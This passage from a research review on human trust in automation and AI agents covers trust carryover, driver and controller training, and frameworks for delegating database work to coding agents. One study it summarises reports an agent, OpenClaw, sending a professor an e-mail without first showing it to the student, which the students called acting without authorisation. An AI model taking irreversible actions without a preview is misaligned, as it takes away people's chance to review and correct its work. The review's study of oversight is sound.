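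Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right, and they carried some of their confidence over from the previous task. For every 10 points of extra confidence in the AI at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points higher in the main analysis, or 4 in a simpler one. Optimistic people giving high estimates every time could produce the same pattern. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next estimate in a model that left out participants' reported beliefs, and optimism can't explain that because the order of tasks was random.

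Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. The same system did all three tasks, so failure at one is some evidence that it may do poorly at the others. The carryover was also far from complete, though the bias is still worth knowing about. If two supervisors' confidence in a coding agent's edits differed by 40 points, then by the main estimate their confidence in its first migration would differ by 12.

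Within each task, participants learned from the AI's answers too slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. They treated each participant's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations, *n*. After the AI's *t*-th answer, the belief should change by:

(result − current belief) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts at 50%, with a belief worth four observations (*n* = 4). One correct answer should raise it by (1 − 0.5) ÷ (4 + 1), or 10 percentage points, to 60%. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which here would mean about 55%. The researchers had estimated *n* from participants' answers about what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. People therefore changed their minds less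 than their own predictions implied.

These beliefs affected reliance. The estimates imply that a participant's odds of letting the AI answer rose by about 20% when they thought it was 10 points more accurate, and fell by about 14% when they were 10 points more confident in their own ability. Participants also handed over more travel and picture questions than grammar questions, as they should have. But the AI's accuracy was always 30% on grammar and 90% on pictures, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI's record from the effect of the type of task.

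### Twenty students and an agent that sends e-mail

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that people trust an agent task by task. They studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech as they used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Before the study, all the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar.

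In a session of about 45 minutes, each student gave the agent five jobs, always in the same order. The agent had to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, draft and send an e-mail to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check that an assignment was ready to submit. After each job, students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5. The e-mail job had the least favourable average rating on all seven scales.

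| Average rating (1 to 5) | E-mail | Range across the other four tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success | 3.70 | 4.30–4.80 |
| Trust | 3.10 | 3.80–3.95 |
| Supervision needed | 2.60 | 2.05–2.35 |
| Usefulness | 3.45 | 4.05–4.35 |
| Understanding beforehand what the agent would do | 3.20 | 3.50–4.00 |
| Wanting the agent to ask before acting | 4.65 | 2.40–2.85 |
| Wanting to check the result | 3.80 | 3.15–3.65 |

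The tasks differed most in how much people wanted the agent to ask first, and on this measure the e-mail differed significantly from every other task. People trusted the agent significantly less with the e-mail than with the file search, the internship comparison or the submission check, but not significantly less than with the schedule. The differences in supervision, understanding and checking could have been due to chance.

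The students' comments explain the demand for approval. All 20 mentioned that OpenClaw sent the e-mail without showing it to them first, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. They also saw it in a much less serious case, when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file.

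The submission check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment. Students still trusted the agent about as much there (3.80) as on the easy tasks, and it was the task where they least wanted the agent to ask first (2.40). The agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and suspect that what matters is whether an action is irreversible and visible to other people. They acknowledge that their design can't separate these two properties. The e-mail also had the lowest rating for success, so students may have trusted the agent less there because it did a worse job.

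Twenty people are enough to detect a difference as large as the one between ratings of 4.65 and 2.85, especially as each person rated every task, but too few to measure it precisely. If the students were a random sample of some larger group, that group's average trust in the agent for the e-mail would probably lie between about 2.7 and 3.5.

More participants wouldn't fix the study's other limits. Only one of the five jobs involved sending anything, that job always came second, and this version of OpenClaw sends without a preview. The study shows that these students felt differently about this e-mail than about the four other jobs, but not how people in general feel about irreversible actions. It also can't show whether the students' trust was justified, because nobody measured how often the agent succeeded at each job.

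### Measuring trust in a particular situation

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system overall, so participants have to average their judgements across situations, as did respondents to the polls O'Neill criticised. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (Holthausen, 2020) introduces a questionnaire that measures a person's trust in an automated car in the situation they have just experienced.

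Two studies measured people's trust in automated driving in specific situations. In the first, people watched videos of automated driving, and their trust scores after a video of a near failure differed from their scores after uneventful ones. In the second, people drove two routes in a simulator. On one route the car only kept itself in its lane, and on the other it also controlled its speed and distance from the car ahead. Both studies supported treating situational trust as separate from general trust, so a general trust score can't simply replace a situational one.

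The scale measures situational trust in Hoff and Bashir's sense, and this trust can change for reasons unrelated to what the car can do. A low score after a near failure might mean that the person now understands the car's limits better, or just that they were frightened. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how well the car handles that situation and compare scores across several situations.

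General trust scores can also stay stable while people forget when to take over from the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then used it on ten drives over two months. Their general trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. But drivers tend to forget limitations they have read about and never met on the road, and a general trust score does not measure this forgetting.

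Even with a separate trust score for each situation, researchers still have to compare trust with capability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies and found three main ways of doing this:

- Most often, researchers check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can pass this test while trusting both far too much.
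- Some researchers correlate trust with reliability. The correlation can be high even if people overreact to every change.
- Eighteen papers compare how much people rely on a system with how much they ideally should. In one experiment, handing 18 images to an automated aid counted as overtrust and handing over only 10 as undertrust. But people may also hand over work because they are busy.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise measures based on reliance. They argue that researchers define calibration and appropriate reliance differently but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. This practice may be less widespread than they suggest, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that studies most often combined questionnaires with observations of behaviour. The criticism is still serious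 for studies that do depend on such counts.

The coding agent described earlier gets 98% of its 90 edits and 60% of its 10 migrations right. If one supervisor checks only the 10 migrations and another checks only 10 of the edits, both let 90 of the 100 results stand, so a count of reliance would be the same for both. But on average, the first lets through 1.8 errors and the second 5.6.

Benk and Sokol also object that calibration assumes somebody knows the right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool for advice as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path, and the hiker takes it, finds no shelter there, slips and is injured. By the usual measure, the hiker was right to rely on the tool. A supervisor could likewise approve a flawless migration to a database that the team should never have chosen. The objection matters less for narrow tasks such as renaming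 a function, where tests can show whether the agent succeeded.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from treating system-wide trust as all or nothing. Lopez and colleagues note that any spread of distrust to a good component counts as system-wide trust, even if the person trusts the bad component much less. The informed students in the drone experiment failed to distinguish the drones by that standard, but they rated the bad drone lowest, so they succeeded by a looser one.

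Differences in method probably explain most of the conflict between the two 2026 studies of AI. Biswas and colleagues asked people what they expected before they had seen the AI attempt the new task, so they had to judge mostly from its earlier performance. Pochampally and colleagues asked for ratings after each task. Their clearest result was also about permission, and someone who is confident that an agent will write a good e-mail may still want to read it before it is sent. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that expectations of competence may carry over between tasks while preferences about control don't, which would fit both sets of results.

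Results also depend on whether researchers measure trust or behaviour, but not in a consistent direction, so neither measure can safely replace the other. In the single-voice house, students' use of the automation was more specific than their trust. In the drone experiment, information made trust more specific but did little to improve performance.

The type of task seems to explain part of the remaining disagreement. People often distinguished little between gauges or drones that did the same job, and more between the subsystems of the pasteurisation plant. But the students with four voice assistants distinguished between them even though their lighting jobs were identical, and expectations carried over between tasks as different as grammar and travel planning. Whether people see one agent or several may matter as much as how similar the jobs are.

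The fighter pilots may have done better because of their expertise, since most of the evidence for the pull-down effect comes from students and online volunteers. But students also made distinctions in the smart-home and OpenClaw studies, and the pilots, unlike the earlier participants, had a realistic simulator and explicit instructions to watch each drone for errors. To find out whether expertise helps, researchers would need to give pilots and students the same drones and instructions.

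## Experiments: what changes when people are told where a system fails

People often fail to work out for themselves which parts of a system are unreliable, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. In the experiment with four drones, information about each drone's accuracy improved students' trust ratings but improved their performance much less. Researchers have tried similar remedies with air traffic controllers, drivers and members of the public. The results depend on how busy people are, what they learn about the system and when they learn it.

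### Air traffic controllers and a conflict detector

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) asked air traffic controllers to look for conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation, with help from an automated tool. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group of controllers learned that the tool would do worse in these scenarios.

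As intended, the warning made the trained controllers trust the tool less in free flight, but the two groups performed equally well overall. The trained controllers detected more of the real conflicts and also reported more conflicts that didn't exist.

Psychologists call this a shift in bias, and they separate it from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a real conflict from a safe pair of aircraft. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

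*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. As an invented example, suppose untrained controllers report 70% of real conflicts and 10% of safe pairs, while trained controllers report 80% and 17%. Both groups have a *d′* of about 1.8, so the trained group raises the alarm more readily but is no better at telling conflicts from safe pairs. Among 10 real conflicts and 90 safe pairs, the trained group would catch one more conflict and raise about six more false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since a missed conflict can end in a collision. But a manager could probably get the same result by asking controllers to be more cautious, without mentioning free flight.

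The trained controllers also reported being more likely, in general, to accept the tool's judgements without question. This was mostly appropriate because the tool was usually right. Someone who knows where a tool is weak also has less reason to doubt it elsewhere. In free flight, however, the same habit would be misuse.

Untrained controllers who trusted the tool more were also more likely to accept its judgements unquestioningly, but there was no such correlation among trained controllers. Perhaps the trained controllers based their decisions more on what they knew about the situation and less on their overall feeling about the tool. If so, the training worked better than the performance scores suggest, though a missing correlation is weak evidence for that.

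### Rerouting aircraft around storms

A later experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found a clearer benefit, but only when people were busy. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) recruited 16 volunteers from an FAA research centre who had no experience of managing air traffic flow. In each of ten scenarios, the volunteers had four minutes to reroute five flights after a storm closed their planned route. Each flight had six alternative routes, worth points based on weather, congestion and delay.

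Volunteers had to wait three seconds to see the details of a route, so looking up all 30 alternatives would have taken 90 of their 240 seconds. In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three for each flight. Volunteers also had to answer messages and report crowded airspace, which required 8 responses in a low-workload scenario and 20 in a high-workload one.

One version of the tool gave good recommendations for eastbound flights and bad ones for westbound flights, and the other version did the reverse. All the volunteers knew that reliability would vary from scenario to scenario, but only half saw three slides explaining the pattern and received a card summarising it. Everyone saw the direction of the flights and the version of the tool before each scenario, so the trained volunteers could predict whether the recommendations would be good.

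Woroch and colleagues show the average route scores only in graphs, but they give statistical tests comparing the trained and untrained groups. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Scenarios | Test of trained against untrained | *p*-value |
|---|---|---:|
| No tool | F(1,14) = 0.01 | 0.942 |
| Tool, all scenarios | F(1,14) = 3.35 | 0.089 |
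| Tool, low workload | t(14) = 0.39 | 0.703 |
| Tool, high workload | t(14) = 2.99 | 0.010 |

Under high workload, the trained group's advantage works out at about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, but with only eight people in each group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6. Woroch and colleagues think volunteers with little else to do had time to compare the routes themselves, so they didn't need to know when the tool was good. On their account, busy volunteers didn't have that time, so it helped them to know when they could simply take the recommendation.

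The training also improved the resolution of people's judgements. On a scale from 1 to 10, trained volunteers rated the tool's performance at 7.19 in reliable scenarios and 4.03 in unreliable ones. Untrained volunteers rated it at 5.46 and 4.75, even though they saw after every scenario how the recommended routes had scored. Trained volunteers also said they relied on the tool more when it was reliable, while untrained volunteers said they relied on it about equally in both kinds of scenario.

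It's less certain that this better judgement led to the better scores. If trained volunteers did well by rejecting bad recommendations, their advantage might have been greatest when they were busy and the tool was unreliable, but there was no significant interaction of that kind. They also said they were more likely to use the tool's suggestions in general (6.56 against 4.81), so part of their advantage may have come from using the tool more, much as Masalonis's trained controllers became more accepting overall. Sixteen people are too few to separate these explanations.

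The volunteers' reports about workload were also inconsistent. At the end of the experiment, they rated their likelihood of using a suggestion at 6.63 when busy and 4.75 when not. But their ratings of reliance after each flight averaged 5.16 under high workload and 5.14 under low workload, a difference that was statistically significant but far too small to matter. A supervisor who says "I check less when I'm busy" may be right, but someone should compare that with what the supervisor does at the time.

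The stakes were also low. Even in unreliable scenarios, a single recommendation was always the second- or third-best of the six routes, so a volunteer who wrongly accepted it lost only some points.

How people learned the task seems to have mattered little. In *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) trained eight more novices with slides alone and compared them with volunteers who had also practised interactively during the lesson. Interactive training improved scores in the first practice scenario but not in the main task.

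The FAA's later *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) recommends telling users the conditions under which a tool's recommendations will be more and less reliable. The handbook also draws on research beyond the rerouting experiments, which tested only novices. Woroch and colleagues expect that experienced traffic managers may prefer familiar solutions, even when they are busy and the tool's solutions are better.

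### Percentages and conditions

Woroch and colleagues chose to describe conditions instead of giving percentages because of an earlier laboratory study by Wiegmann. Some of Wiegmann's participants responded to a stated reliability, such as 80%, by agreeing with the automation about 80% of the time. This sounds reasonable but works badly. If there are two possible answers and a person picks at random which recommendations to reject, they will be right in this proportion of cases:

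0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

People who know only that the automation is right 80% of the time would also be right 80% of the time if they always agreed with it. Instead, they reject many good recommendations along with the bad ones, because they know how often it fails but not when. If they are told the conditions under which it fails, they have some idea of which recommendations to reject. Likewise, a supervisor who knows only a coding agent's average success rate doesn't know when the agent is likely to fail.

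Knowing the conditions under which a system fails may also help people notice failures that are rare. People tend to monitor highly reliable systems poorly because there is usually nothing to find. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told operators how the automation's reliability depended on context. Under constant, highly reliable automation, these operators detected significantly more failures than participants in previous experiments, who had no information about reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that the operators understood the automation better and so directed their attention more efficiently.

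This result is more encouraging than Masalonis's, because the operators caught more failures and didn't merely report different levels of trust. But the comparison group came from earlier experiments, so differences in the participants or procedure could explain some of the improvement.

### Information that changed how people drove

Driving experiments show that what drivers are told about a system beforehand can change their behaviour as well as their trust. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describes a simulator study by Körber and colleagues in which some drivers received training that played down the limits of an automated driving system. These drivers trusted the system more than drivers whose training emphasised its limits, and they took longer to take control when a stationary vehicle blocked the road.

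Emphasis can affect what people expect of a system and how they use it, even when they receive the same safety information. In an experiment for the AAA Foundation, a US road safety charity, Singer and Jenness gave participants different descriptions of the same driver assistance system. For half the participants, the materials called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed its capabilities and convenience. For the other half, the materials called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version left out important safety information or contained anything false. DeGuzman reports that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the system to cope with situations beyond its capabilities. They also spent more time with their hands off the wheel when they drove the car.

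Advance information has an obvious weakness, which is that people must remember it and recognise the situation when it arises. A continuous display avoids some of this difficulty by showing how close the system is to its limits at that moment. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built one for adaptive cruise control, which can brake only so hard. Their display combined the difference in speed between the two cars with two other measures:

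time headway = distance ÷ own speed

time to collision = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another travelling at 25, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and would hit the other car in 9 seconds. The display showed these measures as a yellow shape that moved down the screen as the headway shrank, grew taller as a collision came nearer, and widened as the difference in speed increased. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking, so a driver could watch the shape approach them. The shape faded from yellow to grey in rain, which weakened the radar signal, and froze whenever the sensor failed.

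Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers in a simulator. In heavy traffic, drivers who had it were more likely to switch off the cruise control before it reached its limits. When the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle, they also braked faster and more consistently, kept a safe distance and had no collisions. This is some of the best evidence that showing people a system's limits can change what they do. The display tracked changes from one moment to the next, which a manual can't describe.

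The display also helped people keep a steady distance when driving manually, so some of its benefit may have come from making it easier to follow another car rather than from understanding the cruise control. Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them when the system fails, but they compared their display with no display, not with a warning.

It may be hard to build a similar display for a coding agent. Cruise control's limits depend on a few quantities that a car can measure, but nobody has an equally simple measure of how close an agent is to botching a migration. A display could at least show related conditions, such as whether the tests are running or the agent has access to the live database.

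### Information that changed only what people said

Knowing in advance what could cause a malfunction can keep people's trust steadier. Drivers tend to trust an automated car less for a while after an unexplained malfunction, but their trust may show no clear drop if they already knew what could go wrong. However, steadier trust isn't necessarily better, and it doesn't show that these drivers would take over at the right time.

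*Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, a 2022 MIT thesis by Forsey-Smerek, tested cues that appeared during a task when a change in the environment or the type of task significantly affected how far people should trust the automation. Because they appear only at those moments, such cues would seem to combine the advantages of training and a continuous display. The 64 participants, who worked through a simulated mission, generally found the cues helpful but not necessary, and less useful when they appeared too often. Problems with running the experiment prevented firm conclusions about whether the cues improved trust calibration, and so far the evidence for such cues consists mainly of people's opinions of them.

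*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers showed 418 people in the UK an AI skin cancer detector's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal. The other four groups received no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples, or one of each.

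People who learned about this limitation rated individual predictions differently from people who received no examples. The two groups' overall trust in the system did not differ significantly once the analysis adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. Ventura and colleagues interpret this as evidence that disclosing limitations affects judgements of particular cases.

However, the people who were warned about the limitation had also seen one confident and one unconfident example, so the best comparison is with the group that saw both examples but received no warning. These two groups did not differ significantly. The warning was specific, but it gave participants little help in deciding which predictions to doubt, because they could not tell from an image whether a slight change in brightness would have altered the result.

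Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. Each person received one of five sets of images. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust in individual predictions was, while the introductory information added only about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between sets, so calibration could vary even if trust did not. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, and the AI was right 65% of the time in one set and 85% in another, people would be 5 points off in the first set and 15 in the second. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, so people probably learned less from the images than the 31% figure suggests.

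Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to rely on the AI. Each person's 15 ratings could therefore show what they thought about the predictions, but not whether a warning would stop anyone from wrongly ignoring a suspicious mole.

### Learning the limits or learning to watch

Driver assistance systems have so many limits that some researchers doubt whether drivers should try to learn them. A manual may list bad weather, missing lane markings, stationary vehicles and many other conditions. DeGuzman calls the usual approach, teaching drivers these limits, limitation-focused training. She argues that it is unrealistic to expect drivers to memorise such a list, especially as they need no training to use the systems and forget limits they never encounter. Her alternative, responsibility-focused training, teaches that the system can always fail and that the driver must keep watching the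 road.

Good evidence supports teaching specific limits. DeGuzman cites a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control doesn't react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another, by Carney and colleagues, people trained with an owner's manual took over faster than people who had used the system for six months, and people with neither training nor experience were slowest.

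But knowing a limit doesn't guarantee that a driver will act on it. Victor and colleagues taught drivers about the limits of a system that controlled both speed and steering, then had them drive on a test track with an inflatable car in the way. The car they drove also reminded them to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 30% of the drivers hit the inflatable car, and many of them said in interviews that they had trusted or expected the system to avoid it. Since these drivers had both the reminders and the list of limits, the result counts equally against relying on either.

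DeGuzman's survey found that knowledge of driver assistance systems had no significant effect on trust or intended reliance among drivers who had already used them. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) then compared the two kinds of training more directly, using videos in an online study. The two approaches did not differ in their effect on knowledge or intended reliance, and both lowered trust for scenarios that the systems might not handle. In interviews, however, some people who had never used driver assistance became less interested in it after learning about its limits. Teaching people a long list of failures may therefore lead some of them to avoid a useful system instead of misusing it.

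*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) measured drivers' behaviour in a simulator. One group received training focused on limitations, another received training focused on responsibility, and a third received none. All three groups used a system that reminded them to watch the road. When there was no sign of trouble ahead, the responsibility-focused group made fewer glances of three seconds or more at another task than either of the other groups. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers more than 80 metres in three seconds.

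DeGuzman also found that the limitation-focused group took over more slowly than the other two, including the group with no training. People who have learned a list of dangerous situations may assume that anything not on it is safe, or they may lose time comparing the road with the list. The experiment doesn't show which explanation, if either, is correct.

This is fairly strong evidence against limitation-focused training in the form DeGuzman tested, but it doesn't clearly favour general vigilance. The responsibility-focused training included particular events, and it had additional benefits when drivers met those events in the simulator. For example, they spent more of their time looking at cues that something was about to happen. So even this training seems to have worked better where it was specific.

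People also find general vigilance difficult. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* argues that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay constantly ready, because they have trouble taking over at once when automation fails. Telling drivers that they are responsible may make them look away less, but it can't make them monitor the automation perfectly.

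The aviation and driving results may conflict mostly because the settings differ in how many limits people have to remember and how easily they can recognise them. The volunteers in the rerouting experiment had to learn one rule about two versions of a tool and two directions of flight. They had a card to remind them, and they knew before each scenario whether the rule applied. A driver has to remember a much longer list of limits, notice when one applies, and act within seconds.

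Supervising a coding agent is usually more like rerouting aircraft in this respect, because a supervisor can recognise a migration before approving it, and the change can often wait while they read it. So it is probably worth telling supervisors about a few serious weaknesses that they can identify in advance. A list of fifty would be more like an owner's manual, and a supervisor who remembered only some of it might treat everything else as safe. Supervisors would still need a default rule for work that isn't on the list.

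## Rules and standards: how supervisors state when they rely on an agent

Knowing a few of a system's limits seems to help people most when they can recognise those limits in time. On a software team, somebody has to write the limits down. "I trust the agent with our database" could mean that the agent may read a table or that it may delete one unsupervised at night, and a colleague who takes over the agent for a week needs to know which.

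A usable statement of when a supervisor relies on an agent covers eight things: the task, the conditions, the actions the agent may take, the largest acceptable harm, the evidence, the sign that a person must take control, the rule for cases nobody listed, and the date of the next review. Driving, medicine and AI have established ways to record some of these.

### Rewriting "I trust the agent with our database"

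Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database, and a coding agent writes the migrations. The team has a test copy as well as the live database. The supervisor could replace the vague sentence with this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | The agent writes migrations for the orders database. It doesn't manage user accounts or tune slow queries. |
| Conditions | It works on the test copy, and only when the automated tests are working and last night's backup succeeded. |
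| Permitted actions | On the test copy, the agent may read tables and add tables or columns without asking. It asks before it changes or deletes existing data. Only engineers run migrations on the live database. They run column additions unread and read everything else first. |
| Largest acceptable harm | Half a day's work to rebuild the test copy, or ten minutes of slow service for customers. No lost orders. |
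| Evidence | Since August, engineers have read 60 column additions and found no faults. They found faults in 4 of 15 migrations that moved existing data. |
| Return of control | The agent stops and alerts the engineer on duty if a test fails twice or the number of orders changes during a migration. |
| Unlisted cases | The agent asks first. If nobody answers, it leaves the work undone. |
| Review | 1 March, or sooner if the model, its tools or the database product changes. |

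Permitted actions are easier to list for a database than for most work, because nearly everything a program does to stored data is one of four operations: create, read, update or delete. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of when people hand such operations to an AI agent, notes that the operations naturally differ in risk. Reading a table doesn't change it, while a deletion may be permanent. Reading can still cause harm, for example if an agent copies customers' addresses into a report that goes to the wrong person.

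A limit on harm does little if the agent can exceed it. The engineers don't read column additions, so a mistaken deletion in one could go unnoticed. If the shop can't accept a lost order, engineers should run the additions from an account without permission to delete orders. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) generalises this idea by describing a way to turn written policies into automatic checks on each action. The checks cover the agent's role, the data, the tool, the budget and any human approval the action needs.

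The more harm a missed fault could do, the more evidence supervisors need before they rely on an agent. If 5% of the agent's column additions were faulty, the chance of 60 clean ones in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so after such a run the true fault rate is probably below 5%. That is enough evidence if missing a fault is ten times as bad as doing a check, because checking is then worthwhile only when the fault rate is above 10%. If missing a fault is fifty times as bad, the threshold drops to 2%, and the engineers would need about 150 clean additions in a row before they stopped reading them.

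A test or a simple count can detect the signs that the agent should return control. An instruction like "Stop if something looks wrong" would leave that decision to the agent, which may have misunderstood the migration.

Not every agent needs all this. For the assistant that suggests document titles, "use any title you like" is probably enough.

### Operational design domains

Carmakers have a standard term, "operational design domain", for the conditions under which an automated driving feature should work. SAE J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International, defines the term. The conditions can include road type, speed, weather and time of day. For example, a traffic-jam feature might work only on motorways, below 60 kilometres per hour and in dry weather.

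The equivalent for a coding agent might be one database product, tables with fewer than a million rows, and a working set of tests. "Simple migrations" would be too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether a migration is simple.

An operational design domain specifies where a feature should work, but not how well it works there. A manufacturer could define one precisely for a feature that brakes too late in one of every hundred traffic jams. The limit on acceptable harm, and the evidence that the feature stays within it, must come from another source.

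J3016 numbers driving features from Level 0 (no sustained automation) to Level 5 (automation that can drive wherever a person could), and a feature's level determines what happens at the edge of its domain. At Level 2, the feature steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to notice when conditions no longer suit it. At Level 3, the feature detects this and alerts the driver to take over. At Level 4, it can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. Similarly, if an agent works overnight while its supervisor is asleep, a request for help gets no answer, so the agent has to be able to stop by itself and leave the database in working order.

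*Trust in automated vehicles* warns that drivers' misconceptions will probably increase as automation becomes more reliable and works in more conditions. This is plausible, since a driver who rarely reaches the automation's limits has few chances to learn them. A team that extends its agent's permissions every month may have the same problem.

### Levels of automation and autonomy

J3016's levels belong to a tradition that, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone.

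A level is a short, convenient way to describe how a person and a machine share control, but it doesn't show whether that arrangement is sensible. If the machine's abilities vary by task, a single level will give it too much control over some tasks and too little over others.

Some later scales deal with this by rating parts of a system separately. Parasuraman and colleagues gave separate levels to the four functions of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding agent could then have a high level for finding the tables a migration affects and a low level for running the migration. J3016 gives levels to features rather than to whole cars, so one car can have a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 2 feature for other roads.

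*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), by contrast, combines four separate dimensions of authority in software work into five levels, AL0 to AL4. If each dimension had just two independent settings, there would be 16 combinations, so five levels would lose some detail.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user. Applied to a migration, they would work roughly like this:

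| Level | User's role | How the migration proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the migration and asks the agent for help with particular steps. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the steps, and the user can take over any of them. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only if it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. |
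| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can only read the log or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. This improves on the idea that better agents should automatically get more freedom, since even an excellent agent's deletions may need approval.

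However, Feng and colleagues return to a single label in their proposal for certifying agents. An outside body would test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. They also sketch a way to measure an agent's level. Evaluators would first run the agent alone, then gradually add human help until it reaches a target success rate on all the main tasks.

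Suppose the target is 90%. The coding agent gets 98% of routine edits right by itself, but needs a consultant's help to reach 90% on migrations. Under a single certificate, it would be Level 3 for everything, so its users would have to answer questions about edits it could do alone. Separate certificates for edits and migrations would avoid this.

The certificates do include a good rule for review. A change in the agent's specifications or surroundings can make a certificate invalid, and the developer then has to renew it. One of the paper's examples is a new tool that can manipulate a database, which creates new situations where the agent might need approval. The database statement above has an early review for the same reason.

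Even researchers find autonomy hard to label consistently. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 26 works on AI systems that do research by how autonomous each system was and which materials its developers had released. Second coders agreed with the original labels less often on autonomy than on released materials. A team can probably agree more easily on whether somebody reads every migration than on whether the agent is at Level 3 or Level 4.

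### Entrustable professional activities

Medical training has a way to entrust work to trainees task by task, rather than giving each trainee a single label. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed entrustable professional activities, units of work a supervisor can delegate once a trainee is ready. Examples include admitting a patient, inserting a catheter into a large vein, and handing patients over at the end of a shift.

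For each activity, the supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee needs. The usual scale has five levels:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the work with a supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee might therefore admit patients alone but insert catheters only with a supervisor in the room. For the coding agent, a supervisor could grant level 4 for routine edits and level 2 for migrations that move existing data. Setting levels by task makes trust specific to the situation and is easy for a busy person to remember. It is probably the best of the established models for supervising an agent.

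This approach depends on facts about people that may not hold for agents. A doctor who can manage a complicated pneumonia can almost certainly manage a simple one, so a supervisor can judge the doctor on the whole activity from a sample of cases. Language models can fail on simple cases even when they handle complicated ones, so a supervisor needs to define narrower activities for an agent or gather evidence from a wider range of cases. An update can also change an agent overnight, which doesn't happen with trainees.

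The levels also rely on the trainee to recognise an unusual case and call for help, so medical supervisors are more likely to give freedom to a trainee who admits to being unsure. With an agent, it is safer to write down the signs that a person should step back in, such as a repeated test failure.

### Reliability profiles

An agent's average success rate is weak evidence for any of these forms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a profile of twelve measures covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

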